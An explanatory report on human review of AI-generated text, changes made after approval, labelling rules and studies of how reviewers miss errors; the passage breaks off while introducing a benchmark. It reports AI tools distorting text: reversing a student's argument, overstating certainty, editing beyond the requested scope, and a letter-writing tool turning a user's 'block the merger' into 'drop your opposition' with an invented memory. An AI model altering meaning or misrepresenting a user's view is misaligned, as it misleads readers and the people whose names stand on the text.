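# Human approval and automatic changes to AI-generated text, and the labelling of adapted text

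## From draft to reader: approval, later changes and labels

Organisations that publish AI-generated text often have a person review it first. The person corrects the model's draft and approves a final wording for publication under the organisation's name or their own. In many publishing systems, though, software changes the text after approval. It may trim a notice for a phone screen, fix the grammar, write a new headline, simplify the language or translate the text, so readers can get wording that the person never approved. The publisher has to decide which of these changes can go out as they are, which need new approval, and how much to tell readers about them.

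Weather warnings in the United States already go through a process like this, except that forecasters write the original text. The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations*, a public information page, lists three steps: local offices issue forecasts and warnings in English, AI language models translate them automatically, and readers get the translations in near real time. The list includes no human review between the second and third steps. As of December 2025, the translations covered five languages and about a quarter of forecast offices took part, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

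In this section, the *approved version* is the exact wording that a named person or editorial body accepted for publication. The wording has to be exact because someone who approves a notice has not judged a shorter version made later. A *change after approval* is any alteration that software makes to the approved version before or while readers see it. An *adapted text* is a summary, translation, simplification, new headline or other version that a model made from an existing text.

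### One notice, five changes

Suppose a health agency asks a model to draft a notice about a respiratory infection. A medical officer at the agency reads the draft, checks it against the agency's own advice and approves it. (The notice and its advice are both fictional.) It contains this sentence:

> Most people can return to work after five days if they have no fever.

The agency's publishing software then makes five changes, each of them starting from the approved version.

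| Change after approval | What readers get |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction | "Recieve" becomes "receive" elsewhere in the notice; the sentence stays as it was |
| "Most people" becomes "People" | People can return to work after five days if they have no fever. |
| Cut to fit a phone screen | Most people can return to work after five days. |
| Easy-reading version | You can go back to work after 5 days. Do not go to work if you have a fever. |
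| Spanish version | La mayoría de las personas puede volver al trabajo después de cinco días si no tiene fiebre. |

The spelling correction changes two letters and leaves every claim intact, as long as the software found a real misspelling. If a tool "corrected" the name of an unfamiliar medicine to that of a more common one, the text would refer to a different medicine.

Shortening "Most people" to "People" saves five characters but makes the advice somewhat more certain. It is hard to say by how much. The approved sentence allows for exceptions, since some people, perhaps those with weak immune systems, need longer even without a fever. "People can return to work" can still be read that way, because English speakers often use a bare plural for things that are only generally true. But a reader with a weak immune system no longer sees the one word that might have made them pause.

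The phone version is 22 characters shorter and leaves out the condition about fever. The shorter sentence may still be true, because if most people have no fever by the fifth day, most people can go back to work. But readers who still have a fever, for whom the condition was written, no longer learn that it matters. Checking that the new sentence is accurate is therefore not enough.

The easy-reading version drops "most", addresses the reader as "you" and turns the condition into a separate instruction. That instruction is stricter than the approved version, which covers when people without a fever can return but doesn't explicitly bar everyone else. The medical officer has never seen the stricter wording, though they might well be happy with it.

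The Spanish version may keep every claim even though it replaces every word. Part of the difficulty is that the medical officer may not read Spanish and so can't tell whether it does. A correct translation can also fail some of its readers. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, an account of the weather service's translation programme, report that forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had traditionally written "tronada" for "thunderstorm". When the programme polled bilingual staff, Cubans and Mexicans, for instance, did not recognise the word, and the software now uses "tormenta" or "tormenta eléctrica".

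An experiment with an official earthquake notice illustrates how a bad translation can mislead readers. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) had ChatGPT translate safety instructions from the Australian state of Victoria into Spanish and Chinese, then asked native speakers what they would do. The English text warns people not to use a doorway unless they know it is strong, load-bearing and close by. The Spanish translation used "puerta", which normally means the door itself. Only 44% of the Spanish-speaking students understood that the advice was about sheltering under a door frame. Another 27% thought it meant they shouldn't go through a doorway, and 19% thought it meant they shouldn't open a door.

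These figures overstate how bad the translation was as a whole, because the researchers had picked out phrases that looked wrong and put them together in a shortened text. They also used a model from 2024 with a one-line prompt, and a more detailed prompt improved the results considerably. They still want a person to revise such translations, both to catch errors and to take responsibility for the ones that remain. A better model doesn't remove the second reason.

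A *minor change* leaves the text's claims, their certainty, their conditions and the text's intent as they were. A *substantive change* alters what the text asserts, how strongly, about whom, under what conditions or with what intent. Of the five changes, the spelling correction looks minor and the phone version looks substantive. The other three are harder to classify, and the term "adapted text" doesn't help, because a translation is an adapted text whether or not it preserves the claims.

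The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are non-binding and explain part of the EU's AI Act, draw a similar line, but theirs also includes style. Editing stops being "standard" once it materially affects the "meaning, style or intent" of a text. The Commission counts spelling fixes and AI translations as standard editing, but not summaries or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. The Spanish notice would therefore probably count as standard editing, while the easy-reading notice probably wouldn't. But the Commission drew up the list to decide which AI output must carry a hidden technical mark, so the list doesn't show that a translated health notice can go unchecked.

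### Checking a change and telling readers about it

For each of the five changes, the agency has to decide whether a competent person must check it and whether readers must be told that software made it. People often treat these as one decision, as if a label could replace a check or a check made a label unnecessary.

The reader with a fever who gets the phone version might learn from a label that software had shortened the notice. The label would not restore the missing condition, and the reader would have little reason to suspect that the missing part applied to them. If the medical officer instead checks the phone version and puts the condition back, the reader gets sound advice but may never find out that a model was involved. Even if the advice is right, whether this is acceptable depends on what one thinks readers are owed.

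*Human review* here means that a competent person examines the substance of a text and can change or reject it. The European Commission's guidelines set a similar standard, with fact-checking as the minimum. A spell-check or a quick sign-off without engaging with the content doesn't count. One of the Commission's examples is similar to the health notice. In it, an official approves AI-generated public safety warnings before they go out, and the civil protection agency is responsible for them.

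A *label* is a statement, visible to readers, that a model generated or changed the text, such as "Software translated this page" at the top of the Spanish notice. A *machine-readable mark* is a signal in the text or its file that software can detect, such as a watermark or signed metadata. People reading the notice would normally not see it. EU law makes the *provider*, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, responsible for marks. The *deployer*, who uses the system under their own authority, is responsible for labels on published text. If the health agency buys its translation software from a company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

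The law links human review to labelling. A publisher may leave the label off a text if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The publisher loses that exemption if AI substantively changes the text after sign-off. Lawmakers chose to make this link, but in everyday publishing both reviewed and unreviewed texts appear with and without labels.

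| | Readers see a label | Readers see no label |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reviews the change** | A newspaper's short AI version of a reporter's story, with an AI disclaimer at the bottom | An AI version that a reporter reworks heavily and publishes under an ordinary byline |
| **Nobody reviews the change** | A health department's website in machine translation, with a warning about the software | A search engine's own title over a news article |

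Both cases in the top row come from McClatchy, a US newspaper chain whose "content scaling agent" uses Anthropic's model Claude to turn reporters' stories into new versions. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an inside account from April 2026, follows a nearly 1,100-word Miami Herald story about a grocery chain's weighing scales. The tool reduced it to a bullet-point version of 212 words, including an AI disclaimer. McClatchy's instructions require a person to review the tool's output before publication. But a McClatchy executive, Kathy Vetter, told staff that drafts which reporters "substantially" rework might not need an AI label, and that reporters at two of the chain's papers had put their own bylines on them.

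Papers using the same tool also labelled its text differently. Pennsylvania's Centre Daily Times used "produced with AI assistance" beside a credit for the original reporting. In Miami the byline read "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter, and in Sacramento it named a senior editor. TheWrap traces these differences to whether a paper had a union and what its contract allowed, not to how carefully anyone had checked the text.

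In the bottom row, the labelled case is the Hawaii Department of Health's *website translation disclaimer*, which warns that Google's software translates the site and that "no automated translation is perfect". The weather service's translation page belongs in the same cell. *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) gives an example of the last cell. In an experiment with search results, Google replaced a headline from the technology site The Verge, "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Nobody at The Verge had approved that wording, and search engines don't normally flag titles they have rewritten. Google described the test as small and said it had no plans to roll the feature out.

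### Why the boundary matters

The simplest rule would be to have a person review every change, but that takes time. In the weather service's San Juan pilot, forecasters worked through each translation in the software and then had one hour to review and edit the result before the system sent it out automatically. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that translating one product, the public advisory on tropical cyclones, took forecasters 45 minutes to an hour before the tool existed, 10 to 15 minutes in 2022, and 5 to 7 minutes in 2023. By 2023, the software could reuse many sentences that people had already checked.

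That is a big saving, but a forecaster still has to spend several minutes on every advisory in every language. At the 2023 rate, five languages would take about half an hour, which may be too long for a warning about a storm that is already close. This estimate also assumes that the office has staff who can read all five languages. Most offices presumably don't, and GAO lists staff capacity among the programme's challenges.

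Newsrooms have had to take on extra checking too. McClatchy assured its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), reporters still had to compare the tool's versions with their own notes, and in at least one article they missed a sentence that mixed up different women's accounts.

Leaving changes unreviewed causes a different harm, first to whoever's name is on the text. If the phone version of the health notice goes out with the medical officer's name at the bottom, a reader who returns to work with a fever will be following advice that the officer never gave. Sometimes the software reverses the meaning. Another Google product, the Discover feed, showed the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" over a PCMag article that had reported the opposite, as CJR also noted. Google says such lines are titles for "trending topics",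 but that does little to help PCMag if readers take them for its headlines.

*I Typed “Block the Merger.” AI Revised it to “Drop Your Opposition.”* (Antell, 2026) describes an extreme case. A lobbying group's web page offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, who was suing to stop a merger of two film studios. Antell typed 14 words thanking the attorney general "for working to BLOCK THE MERGER". The software returned a letter with Antell's name, email address and ZIP code, a made-up memory of struggling to find work, and a closing plea to "drop your opposition" to the merger. The site let people read the letter before sending it, and Antell noticed the change, but someone in a hurry could have sent the attorney general the opposite of their own opinion.

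Journalists have started to treat this as a question of who may use their names. Reporters at two Ohio newspapers withheld their bylines in October 2026 over unreviewed AI summaries. One summary had put a reporter's name in place of a murder suspect's, according to a statement from their union, The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). At McClatchy, reporters in unionised newsrooms demanded that the company keep their names off the AI versions of their stories. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, reports that managers in many of those newsrooms agreed and published the AI versions under editors' names, with a disclosure that AI had helped to produce them.

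## What human reviewers catch and miss

A byline or sign-off shows readers that somebody approved a text, but not what that person did before approving it. The medical officer who receives a model's draft of the health notice can read it for anything that sounds wrong, compare it with the agency's own advice, edit the wording, and then accept or reject the result. Reading may be enough to catch a garbled sentence or a claim that any doctor would know is false. But the officer will probably have to check the agency's advice to notice that the draft gives five days instead of seven.

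An officer who checks each claim in the draft against the agency's advice will find claims that the advice doesn't support. But they won't notice that a condition about fever is missing, because the draft has no sentence about it to check. To find omissions, they have to go through the advice and check that the draft includes each point.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, distinguishes *errors of commission*, such as an invented citation, from *errors of omission*, such as a binding precedent that the draft leaves out. Williams argues that reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle", because a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work that the tool was meant to do. That seems too strong, since experienced readers have expectations about what a text should contain and sometimes notice a gap. And if software has shortened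 an approved text, reviewers can compare the two versions to see what is missing. For a first draft, though, Williams is right that finding omissions can take about as much work as writing the text.

Williams also borrows a way of scoring reviewers from research on automation, which measures how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates matter because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, including the correct output. Much of the evidence on how often reviewers catch errors comes from medicine, where some doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing a model's draft.

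### Doctors editing replies to patients

In a direct test published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

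According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the flawed AI-generated drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the flawed reply unchanged.

Those percentages also imply that at least four doctors edited each flawed draft but left its error in, since at least 13 let the error through and no more than nine sent the draft unedited. In these cases, anyone looking at the edit history would have seen that a doctor had changed the text.

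With only 20 doctors, the estimates are rough, and 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the child's condition when writing the reply themselves. The patients were also fictitious, and doctors may read more carefully when they know the patient. Still, the doctors didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

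### Why errors get past reviewers

One explanation Biro and colleagues offer is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. The term comes from aviation research. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a demonstration by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

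Wrong suggestions were far more common in that experiment than in real screening, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so the effect may not be the same size in a clinic or a newsroom. Reviewers might also be too lenient with a colleague's draft. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors did about equally badly when the same wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert.

The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble ordinary work with a good model, where a reviewer sees many sound drafts before a bad one. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their study grew less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, a better model could make people worse at catching the errors that remain. In a made-up example, an upgrade cuts the share of flawed drafts from 20% to 2%, but reviewers who used to catch a third of them now catch a tenth. Readers would still be much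 better off, with errors in 1.8% of texts instead of about 13%, but the review would contribute very little.

Fluent writing may also hide errors, although Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) offers only a hint that it does. Seven oncologists in Germany examined 50 plain-language summaries that a model had written for cancer patients. For half of them, the model's instructions included examples of an expert's writing. These examples brought the output closer to expert-written text on most automatic measures, but 10 of those 25 summaries contained at least one error that could harm a patient, compared with 5 of the 25 written without examples. The most common faults also changed from problems of language, which are easier to notice, to problems of fact. The samples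 were small and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Across all the summaries, though, 84% of paragraphs had no error, so a reviewer would read a lot of sound text before reaching a dangerous sentence.

Careful reading takes time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted medical note, according to *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns consultations into notes. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

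Omissions are the most common error in AI-written medical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which they made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. O'Kane and colleagues think that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to recognise what isn't there. That sounds right, but the doctors in the Biro experiment caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, as Fox and colleagues point out. Five of the 20 caught the draft that missed the child's ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any of the others. It may be that people are poor at finding both kinds. (The automated checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at omissions.)

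Relying on a tool can make people look less hard for what it has missed. Sánchez describes a small UK study of ten breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to flag was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's help. A reviewer who gets a complete-looking draft might similarly stop searching, though finding a tumour in an image is a rather different task from finding a gap in a text.

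In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received ordinary advice. The course didn't make them immune to the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it. Warning people may help a little. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had read that the AI made mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't been warned. However, noticing that a tool makes mistakes is easier than finding the mistake in a particular draft.

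### What doctors do with drafts in practice

Doctors in working clinics seem far less willing to use AI drafts than the Biro experiment might suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live medical record systems. In three pilots, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. The usual measure of use was how often they clicked "Start with Draft" instead of "Start Blank Reply". In one of these pilots, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also reports low adoption and an almost universal need to edit drafts before sending.

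This doesn't really contradict Biro and colleagues. They asked their doctors to review and edit drafts, while a doctor in a clinic can ignore the draft and start again. An unused draft can't harm the patient, so ignoring drafts offers some protection, though inefficiently. But clinicians may skip a draft because it is too long or too friendly, not because they have found an error. The usage figures also don't measure how many errors remain in the drafts that clinicians do use. In one pilot in the Hu review, doctors kept the pleasantries and changed the substance, which is better than the reverse.

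The drafts also did not clearly save time. Hu and colleagues found no significant reduction in the time clinicians spent replying, and in one study clinicians spent longer reading. AI drafts were longer than human replies in every study that compared them. Clinicians nevertheless reported feeling less burdened. All seven live studies used GPT-4, now an old model, so newer tools may do better on quality and length.

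More recent work at Dartmouth raises the same worry about effort. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that the researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Preum, one of the researchers, warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor and fixing mistakes". When the team adapted the AI drafts to how each doctor communicates, accuracy rose by 33% and editing fell by 26%. The fall in editing looks like a good sign here because accuracy also improved. A publisher that sees only the fall in editing can't tell whether the drafts got better or the reviewers put in less effort.

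### Telling editors that a model wrote the text

If reviewers trust fluent text too readily, one possible remedy is to tell them when a model wrote it. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested how this affects editing. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science and gave each three research paper abstracts to prepare for an imaginary conference. The analysis covers 297 people because three gave malformed responses. Some participants got the original abstracts and others got versions by GPT-4o. Within each group, some were told who or what had written the text and others weren't. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their version.

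The researchers measured editing by *edit distance*, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the first version into the last.

| | Editors didn't know the source | Editors knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written abstract** | 310 characters changed; 73.0% accepted | 248 characters changed; 73.6% accepted |
| **AI-written abstract** | 245 characters changed; 70.6% accepted | 211 characters changed; 77.3% accepted |

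Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI abstracts significantly less than the human ones. They also found the AI abstracts more readable, and editors who found a text readable edited it less. Editors with doctorates were an exception and changed the AI text more.

Editors did not edit AI text more heavily when told its source. Their edits fell from 245 to 211 characters, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.176, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). For human-written text, the fall from 310 to 248 was just significant (p = 0.045). Hazra and colleagues conclude that disclosure mainly affects how people treat human writing, but their figures support this only weakly. The two falls differ by less than 30 characters, with a standard error of about 40, so chance could easily account for the difference. Their test also treated the three abstracts from each editor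 as independent, which probably overstates the evidence for an effect on human text.

Two other differences were not statistically significant. One was the gap between human and AI text among editors who knew the source (248 against 211 characters, p = 0.138). The other was the rise in acceptance of AI abstracts from 70.6% to 77.3% when editors knew the source (p = 0.081), which would be worth testing again.

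A follow-up suggests that counting characters misses part of what changed. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) went back to the keystroke records, dropped 22 sessions in which editors appeared to have used AI, and sorted the remaining edits into four kinds: adding text, cutting it, replacing words or phrases, and restructuring whole sentences or more. Among people with at least a master's degree, those who knew that a model had written the abstract restructured less (down 16 percentage points) and replaced more (up 19). With human-written abstracts, knowing the source had the opposite effect. Less educated editors worked in much the same way on both kinds of text.

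The researchers attribute this to stigma against AI writing. Editors may instead have considered the AI's structure good enough and distrusted its wording; keystroke data can't show why they made their changes. Either way, the shift could matter for review, because someone who only changes words in a health notice keeps the model's selection and order of points and won't add a condition the model left out.

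Neither analysis measured how many errors people caught. The researchers planted no errors and paid editors to produce an acceptable abstract, not to verify one. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect that a note saying "AI wrote this" will make reviewers more thorough, but it doesn't rule out that such a note helps them find mistakes.

### Showing the whole text or only the changes

When software changes an approved text, a publisher can ask the reviewer to read the whole new version or show them only the differences from the last one. Showing the differences would make the omission in the phone version of the health notice much easier to catch, because the medical officer would see "if they have no fever" struck out. In the finished phone version, they would see only a short, correct-looking sentence and would have to remember what used to follow it.

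Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues asked two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to improve particular passages of abstracts that human editors had worked on. The models often changed more than the given passage. They came closer to the human editors when the instructions spelled out the permitted scope, but still made significantly more sentence-level changes. The researchers note that these extra changes are difficult to spot by eye, especially in longer texts. A reviewer who expects one changed word may not check the rest of the text.

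But a change can look harmless by itself and still alter the meaning of the text around it. Suppose the sentence about returning to work in the approved notice is followed by "This does not apply to hospital staff." Software then inserts "Wash your hands often" between the two. A list of differences would show one sensible new sentence, but in the full text, hospital staff now seem to be exempt from washing their hands.

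Showing only the differences also relies on the approved version being correct. If the medical officer overlooked an error the first time, it won't appear among the changes, and nobody will have a reason to look at it again. This is a real risk, given how many errors the doctors missed in the Biro experiment.

A list of differences is nearly useless for reviewing a translation or an easy-reading version, because almost every word has changed. The reviewer needs both texts and has to go through the approved one point by point, checking what happened to each claim and condition in the adapted one.

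The abstract-editing experiments offer only indirect evidence on how to display changes to reviewers, because the researchers didn't vary the display. For short edits, it seems sensible to show reviewers the differences first, since these reveal deletions, and then have them read at least the surrounding passage in its new form. How much they should read probably depends on how serious an error would be.

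### How much a recorded approval tells us

Human review can work very well. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of medical notes from speech-recognition software in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some evidence also comes from patient messages. In one study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, 13 retina specialists judged answers to questions about eye disease and rated those that combined an expert's work with GPT-4's best overall for quality.

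The figure from the Biro experiment is much less favourable. Of the 18 drafts, 4 (22%) contained planted errors. The doctors missed two thirds of those errors, so about 15% of the messages they sent still contained one, assuming they added no new ones. A doctor's approval therefore made a message only somewhat more likely to be sound.

The speech-recognition figure is probably so much better because clinicians checking notes of their own consultations can compare them with what they remember. O'Kane and colleagues mention software that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The orthodontist who gave the instruction has a good chance of noticing the error. By contrast, a doctor reading a plausible reply about a stomach bug has to make the diagnosis again from the patient's message.

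So the same record, "approved by Dr X at 10.42", can stand for very different amounts of checking. If the system keeps the exact wording, the record shows which version a named person accepted, and that they had a chance to stop it. It may also settle who answers for the text. It doesn't show whether they compared the text with its sources, or how likely they were to find an error if they did. Williams makes a similar complaint about New York's courts, where a signature on an AI-assisted filing attests that the signer reviewed it, while evidence of how often such reviews catch errors is missing. (Whether a sign-off meets the legal standard for review is a separate question.)

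A statement that someone reviewed a text doesn't always show that a review took place. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces an AI draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain that already ended with a statement that a named person had "reviewed and edited" it. The statement would have been included even if the sender had changed nothing.

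Edits are better evidence of attention than a click, but they don't prove that the reviewer checked the text carefully. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that minimal editing may mean either that the model was accurate or that the reviewer didn't look hard enough. Heavy editing is ambiguous too, since the doctors who edited flawed drafts still left the errors in. Some corrections also make a text worse. In a study of hospital quality data cited in the same article, the AI was right and the human reviewer was wrong in nearly half of their disagreements.

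A publisher could learn more by comparing drafts with final texts and having someone else judge the changes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes only limited work of this kind on real medical notes. The comparison would still miss errors that everyone overlooked. To estimate those, a publisher could put a few known errors into test drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and count how many its reviewers find. The errors would have to matter to its readers, such as a missing condition in a health notice, and the publisher would have to make sure that no test draft was published.

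## How a model's edits change meaning

A publisher that plants errors in test drafts needs to know what sort of errors its software makes. Many of them involve very small words. Suppose the health agency asks a model to make its approved sentence, "Most people can return to work after five days if they have no fever", read more smoothly, and the model returns this:

> Most people have no fever after five days and can return to work.

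The edit removed only the words "if" and "they" from the original, but it turned a condition that readers could check for themselves into a prediction about the illness, which the agency never made. A reviewer who skimmed both versions might think that only the word order had changed. Someone who still has a fever on the sixth day learns that this is unusual, but not that they should stay at home.

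In one of its five changes, the agency's software dropped "most", which turned the advice into what linguists call a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) give "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as an example and note that models often summarise science this way. They warn that generics can lead to overgeneralisation, especially when audiences interpret them differently.

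Edits can also make a text more precise than its source. If the notice said that a cough can last "about two weeks", software that tends to use figures might write "14 days", and a reader still coughing on day 15 might worry for no reason. A change in tone can also turn an instruction, such as "stay at home", into a suggestion, such as "consider staying at home".

### Changes in certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models strengthen or weaken a claim. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting research findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. At least half of the radiology sentences contained a marker of uncertainty, such as "suggests". In a separate task, the models rewrote the research findings as news for The New York Times and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version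 expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original.

| Task | Lowest share of sentences with changed certainty | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a research finding | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 64.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Rewrite a research finding as news | 44.3% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 38.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
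| Simplify a radiology sentence | 12.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |

Most models raised certainty about one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. Llama, however, weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. In one case, a radiologist had noted extra space behind a patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among the possible explanations. The paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, attributed the space to the disease.

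Most of the shifts behind these percentages were probably less serious than that one. A version counted as changed even if the judge rated it only "slightly" more certain, and people often disagree about such cases. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, so the measure tracks something readers perceive. But many of the changes it counts are probably about the size of the one from "Most people" to "People", and careful editors could disagree about whether they matter.

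The five models were mostly small and cheap, and larger ones did only somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On radiology paraphrases, their rates were nearly equal, at 27.4% and 29.1%. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano on news.

It isn't clear why models tend to make claims sound more certain. Belem and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they rate as true, and found no meaningful correlation. Models may have picked up the confident style of science journalism from their training data, or later training may have rewarded decisive answers, but the experiments didn't test either idea.

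### What happened to 86 student essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's revisions affect a whole argument, not just its certainty. The researchers used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could compare the student's revision with a model's revision based on the same feedback.

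They gave the drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with five kinds of instruction: a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and expanding it. In a paragraph about introducing the cars gradually, one student had written that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude wrote:

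> since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready

The edit reverses the comparison and drops "perhaps". The new sentence also doesn't make sense, since a country where the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits would seem to be ready. Claude then added that America must wait only until it can introduce the cars efficiently, which makes the student sound like a supporter whose only concern is timing.

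The researchers measured such shifts across all the essays using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar content usually get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how far a revision has moved a text. The students' own revisions moved their essays a little, in many different directions. All three models moved them further and in roughly the same direction, into a region where none of the students' essays lay. GPT-5 mini generally moved them the most and Claude the least.

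The models also replaced far more words than the students did. On a measure that compares how often each word appears in two texts, where 0 means no difference, the students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3, and GPT-5 mini's general revisions scored nearly three times as high. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students typically changed any category of emotional language by less than 5%. Even with the "minimal" instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, removing many uses of "I" and "we" from texts that were meant to be opinion pieces.

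Abdulhai and colleagues describe that instruction as asking for necessary corrections only, but the prompt in their appendix told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Unsurprisingly, these edits moved the essays by 0.225 to 0.312, not far from the 0.199 to 0.383 for essays that the models had to expand. The results measure the effects of rewriting, so we can infer little from them about light editing.

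The grammar instruction is a fairer test. Measured with a different embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 when the models didn't see the expert's feedback. When they did, the shift was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Much of the feedback concerned claims and evidence, so the models had in effect received conflicting requests to fix the grammar and to improve the argument. A publisher that wants only a correction could avoid this problem by keeping editorial comments out of the software's instructions.

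Embedding distance is an imperfect measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. If software deleted "no" from "if they have no fever" in a two-page notice, it would reverse the advice but barely move the embedding. Replacing casual words with formal ones throughout could move the embedding a long way without changing any claim. The maps in the essay study also show only two of several hundred dimensions. They are good evidence that the models rewrote more than the students did, and in similar ways. A person has to read the essays to judge whether the models changed the students' arguments, and the researchers give only a few examples of such changes. In one, a paragraph in favour of self-driving cars fairly listed four objections to them. GPT-5 mini kept the conclusion but replaced the objections with a remark that the technology was imperfect.

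Abdulhai and colleagues also found that stances shifted when people used a model to write from scratch. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people without access. People who only consulted it wrote essays much like those written without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

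### Damage over long chains of edits

A model revised the essays only once, but a published text may go through many revisions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens when a model edits the same documents 20 times in a row. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and film subtitles.

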